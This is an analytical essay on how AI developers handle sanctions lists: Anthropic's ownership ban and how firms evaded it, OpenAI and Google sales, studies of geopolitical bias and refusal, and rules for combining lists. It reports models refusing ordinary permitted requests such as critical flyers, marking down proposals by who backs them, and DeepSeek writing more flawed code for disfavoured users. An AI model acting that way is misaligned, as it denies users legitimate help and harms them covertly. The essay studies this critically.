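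The other standard forbids "material support" for organisations or individuals associated with violent extremism or terrorism. The phrase also appears in the American criminal statute on terrorist groups, but Anthropic does not say whose list, if any, it uses to decide which organisations count. The American, EU and Chinese lists differ on Hezbollah, for example, so an accountant at a Hezbollah clinic couldn't tell from this standard whether he may use Claude for the clinic's books.

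### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's strictest rule on access does not come from a sanctions list. By 2025, companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not use its commercial services, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Some Chinese companies gained access through subsidiaries in other countries, so Anthropic changed its terms in September 2025 to stop them.

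Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership subjects it to control from a region where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by owners headquartered in such regions.

Anthropic's ownership calculation resembles OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, but OFAC counts only shares held by people and companies it has blocked, while Anthropic counts shares held by any company headquartered in an unsupported region. Suppose a Chinese company that is on no sanctions list owns 80 per cent of a Swedish carmaker. OFAC's rule does not affect the carmaker, and neither the UN nor the EU sanctions it, but Anthropic's rule bars it from using Claude, even to translate its manuals.

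Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their managers prefer. Their subsidiaries could use Claude to build tools that end up with a hostile military, or copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic ends the announcement by saying that AI should serve "US and allied strategic interests".

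The first reason is somewhat persuasive in the carmaker's case, since its parent might be forced to hand over whatever the carmaker learns. But the rule applies whether or not the carmaker has learned anything a military could use. The last reason is openly about foreign policy. So even a developer that avoided every unilateral list could build a state's foreign policy into its service.

It is unclear whether the rule is overcompliance, because Anthropic expected it to cost money rather than save it. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". But the rule also protects Anthropic against competitors who might copy its models. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted by TRT World, called it the first formal and public ban of this kind by a major American AI company.

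The rule has proved hard to enforce. *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises a July 2026 Financial Times report on how firms got around it. Ant, a Chinese financial company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts from its Singapore business. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, repaid engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Other firms reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's cloud. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

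Anthropic responded by looking for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and it has reportedly asked for government identity documents from accounts it finds suspicious. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, a revised policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 makes access depend on both the user's location and the company's ownership. Some users said that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said that they could still use Claude. If the first group is right, a check meant to find out where people live may also be turning away Chinese citizens who live abroad.

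### OpenAI's and Google's sales in Singapore

OpenAI and Google made the opposite choice about some of the same companies. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of companies it accuses of working with the Chinese military. The Pentagon added Tencent in 2025 and Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

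The sales were legal. The 1260H list does not freeze assets or forbid Americans in general to deal with the companies on it. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) warns mainly of risks for government contractors, their suppliers and companies whose lobbyists also represent a listed firm. Headlines that called the three companies "blacklisted" could easily lead a reader, or a model trained on the headlines, to assume that the list works like the SDN List.

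The list is also unstable and contested. In February the Pentagon posted a version that named Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation. A model trained on that version would have learned a withdrawn list. The June update added 65 companies, 48 of them subsidiaries of the other 17, and removed ten. Alibaba has asked an American court to remove it from the list and calls its listing "arbitrary and capricious".

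The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, provided it can monitor how they use its models and apply its safeguards. OpenAI told the Financial Times that a customer's nationality alone should not decide whether it gets access. Google said that it offers its tools in markets such as Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and conceded that determined users can get around geographical limits.

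OpenAI had also cut off some of these customers before the story appeared. In June it suspended access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and it reported them to the US government. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it. The Pentagon had added Alibaba to its list in the same month, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

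Anthropic made a similar accusation, telling Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fake accounts, which exchanged more than 28.8 million messages with Claude. If this is true, it supports Anthropic's fear of distillation, but also suggests that an ownership rule stops honest subsidiaries more reliably than determined copiers. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and was asking for tighter export controls at the time, so the figures need independent confirmation.

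Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in from. His argument depends on what a model can do, so it is much stronger for a model that can find software flaws than for one that translates manuals. OpenAI's approach gives the carmaker access, but OpenAI may not notice distillation until a customer has collected the answers it wanted.

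| Question about the customer | Anthropic | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in mainland China? | No access | No direct access |
| Is it abroad but majority-owned by a company in China? | No access | Possible access, where OpenAI can monitor use |
| Is its parent on the Pentagon's list? | Irrelevant, as ownership already excludes it | Not a bar in itself |
| Does it appear to be distilling the model? | Breaks the terms | Led to suspension |

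### Do models favour one state's position?

These policies govern who gets an account. They barely cover what a model does once a conversation begins, and a model might favour one state even if no developer gave it a sanctions list. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested for this by changing only which foreign power supported a policy.

He wrote two mild, technical proposals: a shared digital platform for customs, and a shared platform for reporting cyber attacks. Each version told the model that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the proposal, and the model then rated it from 0 to 100. He ran every combination of proposal and supporter ten times. In a second round he asked for a short justification as well as a score. The average scores were:

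| Model | Request | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | Score and reason | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score and reason | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score and reason | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
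| DeepSeek Chat | Score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Score and reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The three American models rated the same text 12 to 49 points lower when China or Russia supported it instead of the United States. Russian support lowered Claude's rating of the customs platform by only one point, but lowered its rating of the cyber platform far more. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, showed almost no preference until it had to give reasons, and then rated Russian-backed proposals 27 points below American-backed ones.

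In their written reasons, the models treated Western support as a sign of credibility and Chinese or Russian support as a warning about surveillance or hidden motives. Some of this may be sensible, since a government's record is relevant to whether to share cyber intelligence with it. Lowering the score of a customs form by so much is harder to defend. The samples were small, and a lower score is much milder than a refusal. Still, a model that marks down a proposal because of who supports it might do the same to a contract because of who signs it.

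A second study seems at first to point the other way. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, also published in July 2026, Chupilkin had four models vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. He used only resolutions on which governments had disagreed. He gave each model the official text of each resolution once, told it to judge the content and not to assume that it represented any country, and had it answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

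GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5, Claude Sonnet 77.8 and DeepSeek 37.8. Chupilkin then looked at the 2,104 that the United States had opposed and that China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) had supported. GPT-5 supported 96.1 per cent of these, Gemini 83.4, Claude Sonnet 65.2 and DeepSeek 36.1. Support was therefore only slightly lower from GPT-5 and DeepSeek when the United States was opposed, but nearly 13 points lower from Claude, which mostly abstained instead.

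To compare models with governments, Chupilkin scored opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. Over the N resolutions on which both a model and a country voted, their agreement is

S = 1 − Σ(model's vote − country's vote)² / 4N.

Scores range from 0 for two voters who always take opposite sides to 1 for two who always agree. For 2001 to 2025, GPT-5's highest score with any of the five permanent members of the Security Council was 0.893, with China. But China and GPT-5 both support most resolutions that the Assembly adopts, so they would often agree even if they had little else in common.

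Chupilkin's other method allows for this. It gives each voter a position θ on a line and each resolution a weight β, and models the voter's inclination to support the resolution as βθ plus random error. A resolution that divides governments along their usual lines gets a large weight. By this measure, GPT-5, Gemini and Claude were closest to Russia, DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four were farthest from the United States.

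These results do not show that GPT-5 shares Russia's foreign policy. Many resolutions combine a popular goal, such as ending hunger, with contested demands about trade or institutions. A model that approves of the goal will tend to support the whole text, while an American diplomat may vote no because of one paragraph. The Assembly also adopted every resolution in the set, so a model that agrees with most things will look close to the majority.

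The two experiments are compatible, because the first showed the model a government's name and the second asked it to judge a text on its merits. A model could reject American arguments in a UN resolution and still treat a Chinese company as suspect. So you can't infer how a model handles a listed company from its general political leanings, and even less from its developer's nationality.

### What models refuse to say about people and governments

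*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined how 14 models answered the request "Tell me about [Person X]" for 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the UN. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3 per cent were refusals. The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ.

Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian and when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A model that followed its home government's sanctions list would instead refuse mostly questions about foreigners, because states mostly list foreigners. These refusals look more like caution about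 people who are politically sensitive at home.

The study also separated refusals by how they reached the user. Some came as error messages, some as identical stock replies, and the rest in the model's own varying words. The first two suggest a filter outside the model, and the last suggests the model's training. This distinction would help anyone investigating a sanctions refusal, since a company can change a filter far faster than it can retrain a model.

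The automatic classifier counted some reasonable responses as refusals. For example, when asked about Michael Collins, Gemini pointed out that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. Asking which one was meant was the right response. Name screening for sanctions has to deal with the same ambiguity.

The Oversight Board more recently studied something closer to the spread of one state's rules abroad. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, using English prompts sent from Australia about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States do not. The Board sent each prompt five times and obtained 13,524 responses.

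When it asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the others. The average conceals large differences:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
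| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although nothing in the prompt placed the user in Thailand. Critics of unilateral sanctions similarly fear that one state's rules will be applied abroad, though the rule in this case was a speech law. Two models from the same company behaved differently, so the difference isn't an unavoidable result of training on the internet.

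The Board could not establish the cause, and local law may not be the main one. Taiwan protects criticism of its government, yet requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and the two Claude models refused these most often. Sensitivity about China seems a likelier explanation than Taiwanese law. When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, the models refused 41 per cent of the time for both groups of countries, so the kind of request mattered as much as its subject.

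Some models also cited policies that they applied inconsistently. They said they could not criticise named world leaders such as Xi Jinping, but then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model refused.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, came closest to testing how a model treats parties on sanctions lists. In 2025 it asked DeepSeek to write computer programs and varied who would use them. The Washington Post reported that DeepSeek refused about three-fifths of the requests on behalf of Islamic State and nearly half of those for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Islamic State is on the UN's list and Falun Gong is not, so a UN listing cannot explain both results. It may not explain the first either, because a model has other reasons to refuse Islamic State. DeepSeek's programs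 for some of the disfavoured users also contained more security flaws, a harm that a count of refusals would not show.

### How to test whether a listing causes a refusal

All these experiments varied the country, person or group, and none varied only whether a party was on a sanctions list. Listed parties differ from others in many ways, including how often newspapers connect them with crime, so a higher refusal rate for real listed companies wouldn't show that the listing caused it.

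A better test would use an invented company, which would also avoid serving anyone who is really blocked. The researcher writes an ordinary request, such as drafting a supply contract for a maker of water pumps, and prepares six versions that differ in one sentence. In the first, the company has no listing and no bad publicity. In the second, newspapers have criticised it but nobody has listed it. In the other four, the UN, the United States, the EU or China has put it on an asset-freeze list. The stated reason for the criticism or listing is the same in the last five versions.

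The newspaper version is the important comparison. If a listing by authority *a* leads the model to refuse a share *r(a)* of requests, and press criticism alone leads it to refuse a share *r(0)*, the effect of the listing is

D(a) = r(a) − r(0).

The difference between D(US) and D(China) then shows whether the model gives one state's list more weight than the other's.

Ten runs per version, as in the endorsement experiment, would be too few. Detecting a rise in refusals from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 answers per version by the usual statistical standards. These should come from 200 different requests, because repeating one request mainly measures how the model reacts to that wording. Testing in several languages would show, for instance, whether a Chinese listing affects refusals more when the user writes in Chinese. Six versions of 200 requests in six languages make 7,200 answers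 for each model, about half the number that the Oversight Board collected in total.

The researcher should repeat the test with a request only for information about the company, such as a summary of its history, since no asset freeze forbids that. A payment task in a simulated environment would extend the test to agents without moving any money. For each task, the researcher should record whether the model helped and how well. The researcher should ask for reasons only in a separate run, because DeepSeek's scores changed so much when it had to explain them.

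| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Listings raise refusals no more than press criticism does | The model reacts to a bad reputation |
| An American listing has a larger effect than a Chinese or UN one | The model gives American lists more weight |
| Only the UN listing has an effect | The model distinguishes multilateral lists from unilateral ones |
| Listings also raise refusals of the history question | The model refuses requests that the sanctions do not cover |
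| Refusals continue after the prompt says the listing has ended | The model ignores delisting |

Tests with an invented company can show how a model reacts when told about a listing, but not whether it has absorbed real lists in training. To test that, a researcher could use parties whose status changed on a known date, such as Alexandre de Moraes, the Brazilian judge who was on the SDN List from July to December 2025. The researcher could send the same requests about him to a model whose training data end before July and to a later version whose data end in the autumn, and repeat this for other judges of his court whom OFAC never put on the SDN List. If refusals rose for de Moraes but not for his colleagues, the most likely cause would be the listing or the news coverage that came with it.

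## Should a listing decide a refusal, or only count as evidence?

Suppose a model refuses to draft a contract for a maker of water pumps because the EU has listed the company. Whether the model is wrong to refuse depends on how it should treat a listing. A developer could treat the list as an authority, so that the model refuses because a competent body has decided. The developer could instead treat the listing as evidence, which raises more suspicion the more carefully that body chooses names. Or the developer could ignore lists and have the model judge only the request.

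Developers have this choice only where the law allows it, for example when only other governments have listed a name or when sanctions do not prohibit the request.

### Following a list as an authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a theoretical authority, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act. A sanctions list used as evidence is like the diagnosis. If the list is used as a practical authority, it is like a speed limit, which drivers should keep to even on an empty road.

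In an influential account of obedience to authority, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a directive replaces a person's own reasons on the matter, rather than being one more reason to weigh. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had objected that a rational person must always act on her own moral judgement. Raz answered that an authority is normally justified if a person who follows it is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" than if he decides for himself.

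Some listings pass this test. Even without a legal duty, a provider has good reason not to help a ransomware group. If Zservers, the Russian company that rented servers to one, applied for an account, the provider would see little more than a company name and a payment card, while the three governments that listed it had investigators. A provider that follows such listings will probably avoid helping ransomware groups more often than one that relies on its own research.

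Raz also held that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The United States' listings of International Criminal Court judges do not meet this condition. It listed Kimberly Prost for a ruling on Afghanistan, which gives a provider in Nairobi no reason to refuse her. On Raz's account, then, OFAC could have authority over some entries and not others. A provider that sorted the entries this way would be judging governments, which it hoped to avoid by following an authority. If it followed the whole list instead, it would still have made a political choice by picking OFAC's list over another.

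It is also hard to know which lists deserve to be followed. Raz's theory requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. It would be hard for sanctions lists to meet the condition, because governments keep much of the evidence behind their listings secret.

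Even a reliable list may come from a body with no right to decide. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory and then governs it well. He thinks the annexing state still lacks authority there because the inhabitants never consented. Similarly, even if OFAC picked its targets better than Kenya's government would, Kenyans could still object that they never consented to OFAC's authority. The UN list is less open to this objection because Kenya's government, if not each Kenyan, has accepted the Security Council's authority.

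A defender of authority can also appeal to coordination. An asset freeze works only if nearly everyone applies it, since a target needs just one willing bank. If every company refused only the people it believed guilty, most targets would find a company that disagreed. This is a good argument for freezing money but a much weaker one for withholding a chatbot's answers, which the target can often find in a library or get from a model that runs on his own computer.

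### What law-following AI would require

In a related argument, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, notes that it builds on the law of agency, under which human agents keep their own duty to obey the law. For example, an American accountant who knowingly pays a blocked company remains responsible even if his employer told him to.

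O'Keefe and his co-authors prefer the law to values that a developer chooses, because developers are a small and unrepresentative group. They argue that a new law in a republic needs broad agreement, that people know where to find the law, and that courts settle disputes about what it means. This approach is attractive for sanctions because no model has to decide whether a banker deserves to be listed, and a customer can look up the rules and predict whether the provider will serve him.

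The point about broad agreement is much weaker here. It depends on people living under laws their own representatives made, so it does not apply to a Brazilian whom an American list shuts out. It also applies poorly to the SDN List within the United States, because Congress does not vote on most of the names.

A model that refuses whenever it sees a listed name would also be a poor example of law-following AI. An agent that followed the law would help the student with the militia's history, and it would pay the clinic if an exemption covered the payment. In Frankfurt, it would also have to consider the EU's blocking statute.

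The proposal leaves open which laws an agent should follow. In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe asked only that an AI comply with "some defined set" of human rules. The 2025 article ranks the law against murder far above the law against jaywalking, but this does not settle where a foreign state's sanctions fall in that ranking.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about concentrated power. If a single judge could reinterpret a law for every law-following agent at once, people would have a strong motive to pressure that judge. They suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such disputes first. A sanctions agency would have even more of this power, because it can add a name without a hearing, and every agent that consulted the list could stop serving that person the same day.

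*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that laws written for people can also be hard to apply to a machine, because many of them depend on intent. The EU's rules on the Russian asset freeze raise a similar difficulty, since they excuse a company that had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. If a customer tells a chatbot that he is buying software for a listed firm, and no employee reads the conversation, it is unclear whether the company had reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

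### How much a listing should raise suspicion

Suppose two authorities examine the same 1,000 trading companies, 200 of which finance a militia. Each authority lists 80 per cent of the guilty companies, but the careful one also lists 2 per cent of the innocent companies, while the careless one lists 20 per cent. These figures are invented, because no authority publishes its error rates.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a listed company is guilty:

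P(guilty | listed) = P(listed | guilty) × P(guilty) ÷ [P(listed | guilty) × P(guilty) + P(listed | innocent) × P(innocent)]

| | Careful authority | Careless authority |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty companies listed | 160 | 160 |
| Innocent companies listed | 16 | 160 |
| Calculation | 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) |
| Probability that a listed company is guilty | 91% | 50% |

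Before any company was listed, each had a 20 per cent chance of being guilty. A listing by the careful authority raises that chance to 91 per cent, but a listing by the careless one raises it to only 50 per cent.

Whether to refuse also depends on the request. Let *p* be the probability of guilt, *H* the harm of helping a guilty company, and *C* the cost of refusing an innocent one. Refusing is the better choice when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as

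*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

For a large payment, helping a guilty company might be nine times as bad as refusing an innocent one. The provider should then refuse whenever the probability of guilt is above 10 per cent, so a listing by either authority is enough. For a small business's ordinary accounts, refusing an innocent company might be three times as bad as helping a guilty one. The provider should then refuse only above 75 per cent, and only the careful authority's listing raises the probability that high. Translating a restaurant menu does so little harm that hardly any listing would justify a refusal.

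This approach deals well with political listings. Nobody disputes that Lockheed Martin sold arms to Taiwan or that Prost joined the ruling on Afghanistan, but neither fact makes it harmful to draft an office lease for either of them, so *H* is close to zero however certain the facts are. The provider can therefore disregard the judges' listings, where the law lets it, and still treat the same list's entry for Zservers as a warning.

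The weakness of treating a listing only as evidence is that somebody has to estimate each list's error rate. The outcomes of petitions to the UN's Ombudsperson are a poor guide, because petitioners are not typical of everyone on the list. Court judgments give some idea of how reliable the EU's listings are, but nothing comparable exists for China's. A developer that assumed an error rate of 2 per cent for the EU's listings and 20 per cent for China's would be making a political judgement unless it could give its reasons.

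The developer should decide how much weight each sanctions list gets and publish the figures, so that people who disagree can challenge them. Leaving the estimate to the model would probably be worse. The American models in Chupilkin's experiment rated proposals lower when China or Russia supported them, and they might discount those governments' sanctions lists for similar reasons.

### Refusing by conduct alone

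A developer could instead base refusals on what is requested, so that the model refuses to help anyone with a chemical weapon but will help anyone with a tax form. This conduct-based rule would work without identifying users or tracking changes to a list. It would also suit models whose weights have been released.

Models already refuse many harmful requests without relying on a list of people. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations of the laws of war. They based the prompts on 161 rules of customary law identified by the International Committee of the Red Cross, including bans on starving civilians and using human shields. Most of the models rejected the unlawful requests.

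The refusals were less reliable when a prompt used technical language or asked for computer code. Adding a short safety instruction made most models explain their refusals better, but more complex prompts still exposed weaknesses. That is a problem for cases like the militia's drone engineer, who could ask why a motor fails under a heavier load without mentioning the militia or a bomb. A farmer with a crop-spraying drone could ask the same question. Refusing both would fail the farmer, but helping both might help to arm the militia's drone.

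Rules about conduct still involve some political choices. Almost every state has joined the treaty against chemical weapons, so refusing to help make such weapons favours no bloc. States agree much less about tools that get around censorship, which one government may ban and another may fund. A developer can also reintroduce foreign policy through exceptions, for example by refusing weapons work to everyone except its own government. But these choices concern kinds of activity, and a critic can argue about them without seeing a secret file on a particular person.

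### False matches

Treating a listing as decisive creates another problem, because a provider must first establish that its customer is the person on the list. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, 100 of them listed, and its software finds 95 per cent of the listed customers but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Real rates depend on the software and the names.

The software correctly flags 95 listed people, but it also flags about 10,000 others who have similar names, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is right. A provider that closed every flagged account would turn away about 105 innocent customers for each listed one. The software is right about 99.9 per cent of innocent customers, but there are so many of them that the false matches still outnumber the real ones.

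If the provider also required a matching date of birth, it might find 90 of the listed customers and wrongly flag only 100 others, so 47 per cent of the alerts would be correct. A model in a conversation usually has no verified date of birth, so its share of correct alerts would be closer to that in the first calculation.

A correct match does not prove that the listing was right. If the careful authority's 91 per cent applied here, the probability that the customer had done what the listing alleged would be less than 1 per cent after a match on name alone, and about 43 per cent after a match on name and date of birth. It is therefore sensible to ask for more identification after a name match. The legal duty not to serve a listed person makes that check more important, but does not make the name match more reliable.

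The mistakes also affect some people more than others. People with common names that officials spell in several ways will trigger more alerts, and the same person may have to prove who he is to one company after another.

### GitHub in Iran, Syria and Crimea

More cautious compliance can harm users, as it did at GitHub, the code-hosting site. In July 2019 GitHub cut off users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from paid accounts and from private repositories, which hold code that only invited people can see. Public repositories stayed open. GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts in countries facing U.S. sanctions* quotes the chief executive, Nat Friedman, as saying the company had tried to do no more than the law required. GitHub gave users no warning because it did not believe American law allowed one, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users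 (Update)*.

GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) says that the company applied restrictions based on where people lived, not their nationality, and offered an appeal to anyone it had flagged by mistake. It adds that some other companies blocked sanctioned countries entirely. Slack, a workplace messaging service, had earlier banned anyone who had logged in from Iran, then corrected the mistake, according to Neowin's *GitHub confirms heavy restrictions in US sanctioned regions like Iran and Syria*.

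Slack's original ban was plainly overcompliance, since it could affect a traveller who lived in Toronto and had once checked her messages in Tehran. GitHub's restrictions are harder to criticise as overcompliance if, as it believed, the law required them. But they still penalised people for where they lived. An Iranian who kept her private code for a children's game on GitHub lost access to it, though neither she nor the game was dangerous.

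The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) argues that the loss of foreign services pushed Iranians towards domestic tools that the state could monitor and censor, and that activists and dissidents suffered most. If so, the restrictions made surveillance easier for the government the sanctions were meant to weaken.

GitHub persuaded the US government to license all its services in Iran, free and paid, as GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced. Making its case took the company two years, according to Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021). GitHub later reopened private and paid services in Syria after Washington eased its sanctions there. A company that treats a list as binding can therefore still ask the government behind it for an exception, though a start-up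 may not have the lawyers or the time.

GitHub's current trade rules still limit users in Crimea to public repositories and allow it to restrict people on the SDN List wherever they are. GitHub infers location partly from internet addresses and payment history, so a trip to a sanctioned region can affect an account. GitHub believes the law prevents users under some kinds of restriction from downloading or deleting their own private code. According to the rules, GitHub also may not sell Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to Iran, Cuba or Russia without authorisation.

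Alena Douhan, the UN Special Rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, and other UN experts raised a more serious case of overcompliance in 2021. A Swedish company had stopped shipping bandages to Iranians with a rare and painful skin disease, although American sanctions make exceptions for medical goods.

A conduct-based rule would have affected almost none of GitHub's users. Treating a listing as evidence would have had much the same result, because living in Iran is very weak evidence that a programmer's code is harmful. Following a list encourages overcompliance because a regulator can fine a company for serving one listed customer but rarely punishes it for turning away a thousand people by mistake.

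### When identity matters

The table assumes that the law leaves the developer free to choose.

| Request | List as authority | Listing as evidence | Conduct alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe for a nerve agent | Stops only listed people | Adds little, since the recipe is dangerous in anyone's hands | Refuses everyone |
| Help with a tax form | Refuses a listed person | Helps, because little harm can follow | Helps everyone |
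| A drone motor that fails under load, with no stated purpose | Refuses a listed customer | Lets a listing prompt a question about the purpose | Helps, and may miss a weapon |
| Payment to an unfamiliar trading company | Stops it if the company is listed | Holds it for checks if the suspicion and the sum are large enough | Cannot tell a harmful payee from a harmless one |

Judging a request by conduct alone works best when the answer itself would be dangerous. It also keeps mistakes by governments and matching software from blocking ordinary requests. A listing is more useful as evidence when a request, like the one about the drone, could plausibly be either harmless or dangerous. Even then, the model needs a reliable way to know who is asking.

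Moving funds is different because the harm depends almost entirely on who receives them. An instruction to send 40,000 euros for "electrical goods" looks the same whether the payee sells appliances or supplies a militia. A provider that lets its agent make payments has to check identities, and the coordination argument is a good reason to follow a list even when the provider is unsure whether the listed party is guilty. The provider can also hold a payment while a person examines the match. The same applies when an agent ships goods or delivers working software that the recipient could sell.

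## How could conflicting lists be combined into one refusal policy?

A provider that checks its agent's payments against several sanctions lists needs a combination rule, which determines whether the agent helps or refuses when the lists conflict. The rule applies only where the law leaves the provider a choice.

### Six rules on nine parties

Suppose the provider consults n lists. Let vᵢ(x) be 1 if list i names party x and 0 if it does not. The number of lists that name x is then

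s(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + vₙ(x).

Under a union rule, the provider refuses a party that is on any of the lists. Under an intersection rule, it refuses a party only if it is on every list. Under a quorum rule, it refuses a party that is on at least k lists, where k is a set threshold. Under a UN-only rule, it follows the UN list and ignores the others.

For a cross-bloc quorum, the provider sorts the lists into blocs of allied governments. A bloc names x if any of its members does, and the provider refuses x if at least m blocs name it. Finally, the provider can follow the law of the place of service by using whatever list the local government enforces.

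The table below applies these rules to the nine parties compared earlier. It treats every listing as a reason to refuse, including China's trade ban on Lockheed Martin. The quorum requires listings from at least two of the United States, the EU and China. The UN has no vote because those three have to adopt its names, so counting the UN as well would mean counting one decision several times. The cross-bloc quorum treats the United States and the EU as one bloc and China as another, and requires a listing from each bloc.

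| Rule | Parties refused | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Union | All nine | Any government can add a name alone |
| Intersection | Al-Qaida, KOMID, ETIM | Any government can keep a name off alone |
| UN only | Al-Qaida, KOMID, ETIM | The five permanent members of the Security Council |
| Quorum, two of three | The same three, Hamas, the Revolutionary Guards and Hezbollah's military wing | Any two that agree; here, mostly the United States and the EU |
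| Cross-bloc quorum, two of two | Al-Qaida, KOMID, ETIM | Each bloc can protect a party from the other |
| Law of the place of service | Eight in Washington, five and Hezbollah's military wing in Frankfurt, four in Shanghai, three where only the UN's list applies | The local government |

The union rule gets worse with every list the provider adds. GIFCT's *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*, a guide from the technology industry's forum on terrorism, notes that the United States designated Iran's Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organisation in 2019 and that Iran designated the American military and the Pentagon in 2020. A provider that included both countries' lists in its union would have to refuse both the Revolutionary Guards and the American military.

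The simple quorum favors the United States and Europe, even though each list has one vote. The American and European votes alone produced all three of its extra refusals, and China could never reach the threshold without one of those two votes. If the provider added Britain and Canada and raised the threshold to three of five, the four Western allies could still have anyone refused without China's vote.

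For these nine parties, the cross-bloc quorum gives the same result as the UN's list. This is expected, since a party that both China and the West want to sanction has a good chance of reaching the UN list unless Russia objects. But the choice of blocs can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In 2016 the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, declared all of Hezbollah a terrorist organisation. With the Gulf states as a third bloc and a threshold of two, the provider would refuse Hezbollah too.

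### What the rules do when lists make mistakes

How well a rule works depends on how often the lists are wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five lists names 70 per cent of true targets (parties that did what the authorities want to stop) and 2 per cent of innocent parties. Suppose also that the lists are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

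If each list names a party with probability p, the probability that at least k of the n lists name it is

P = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

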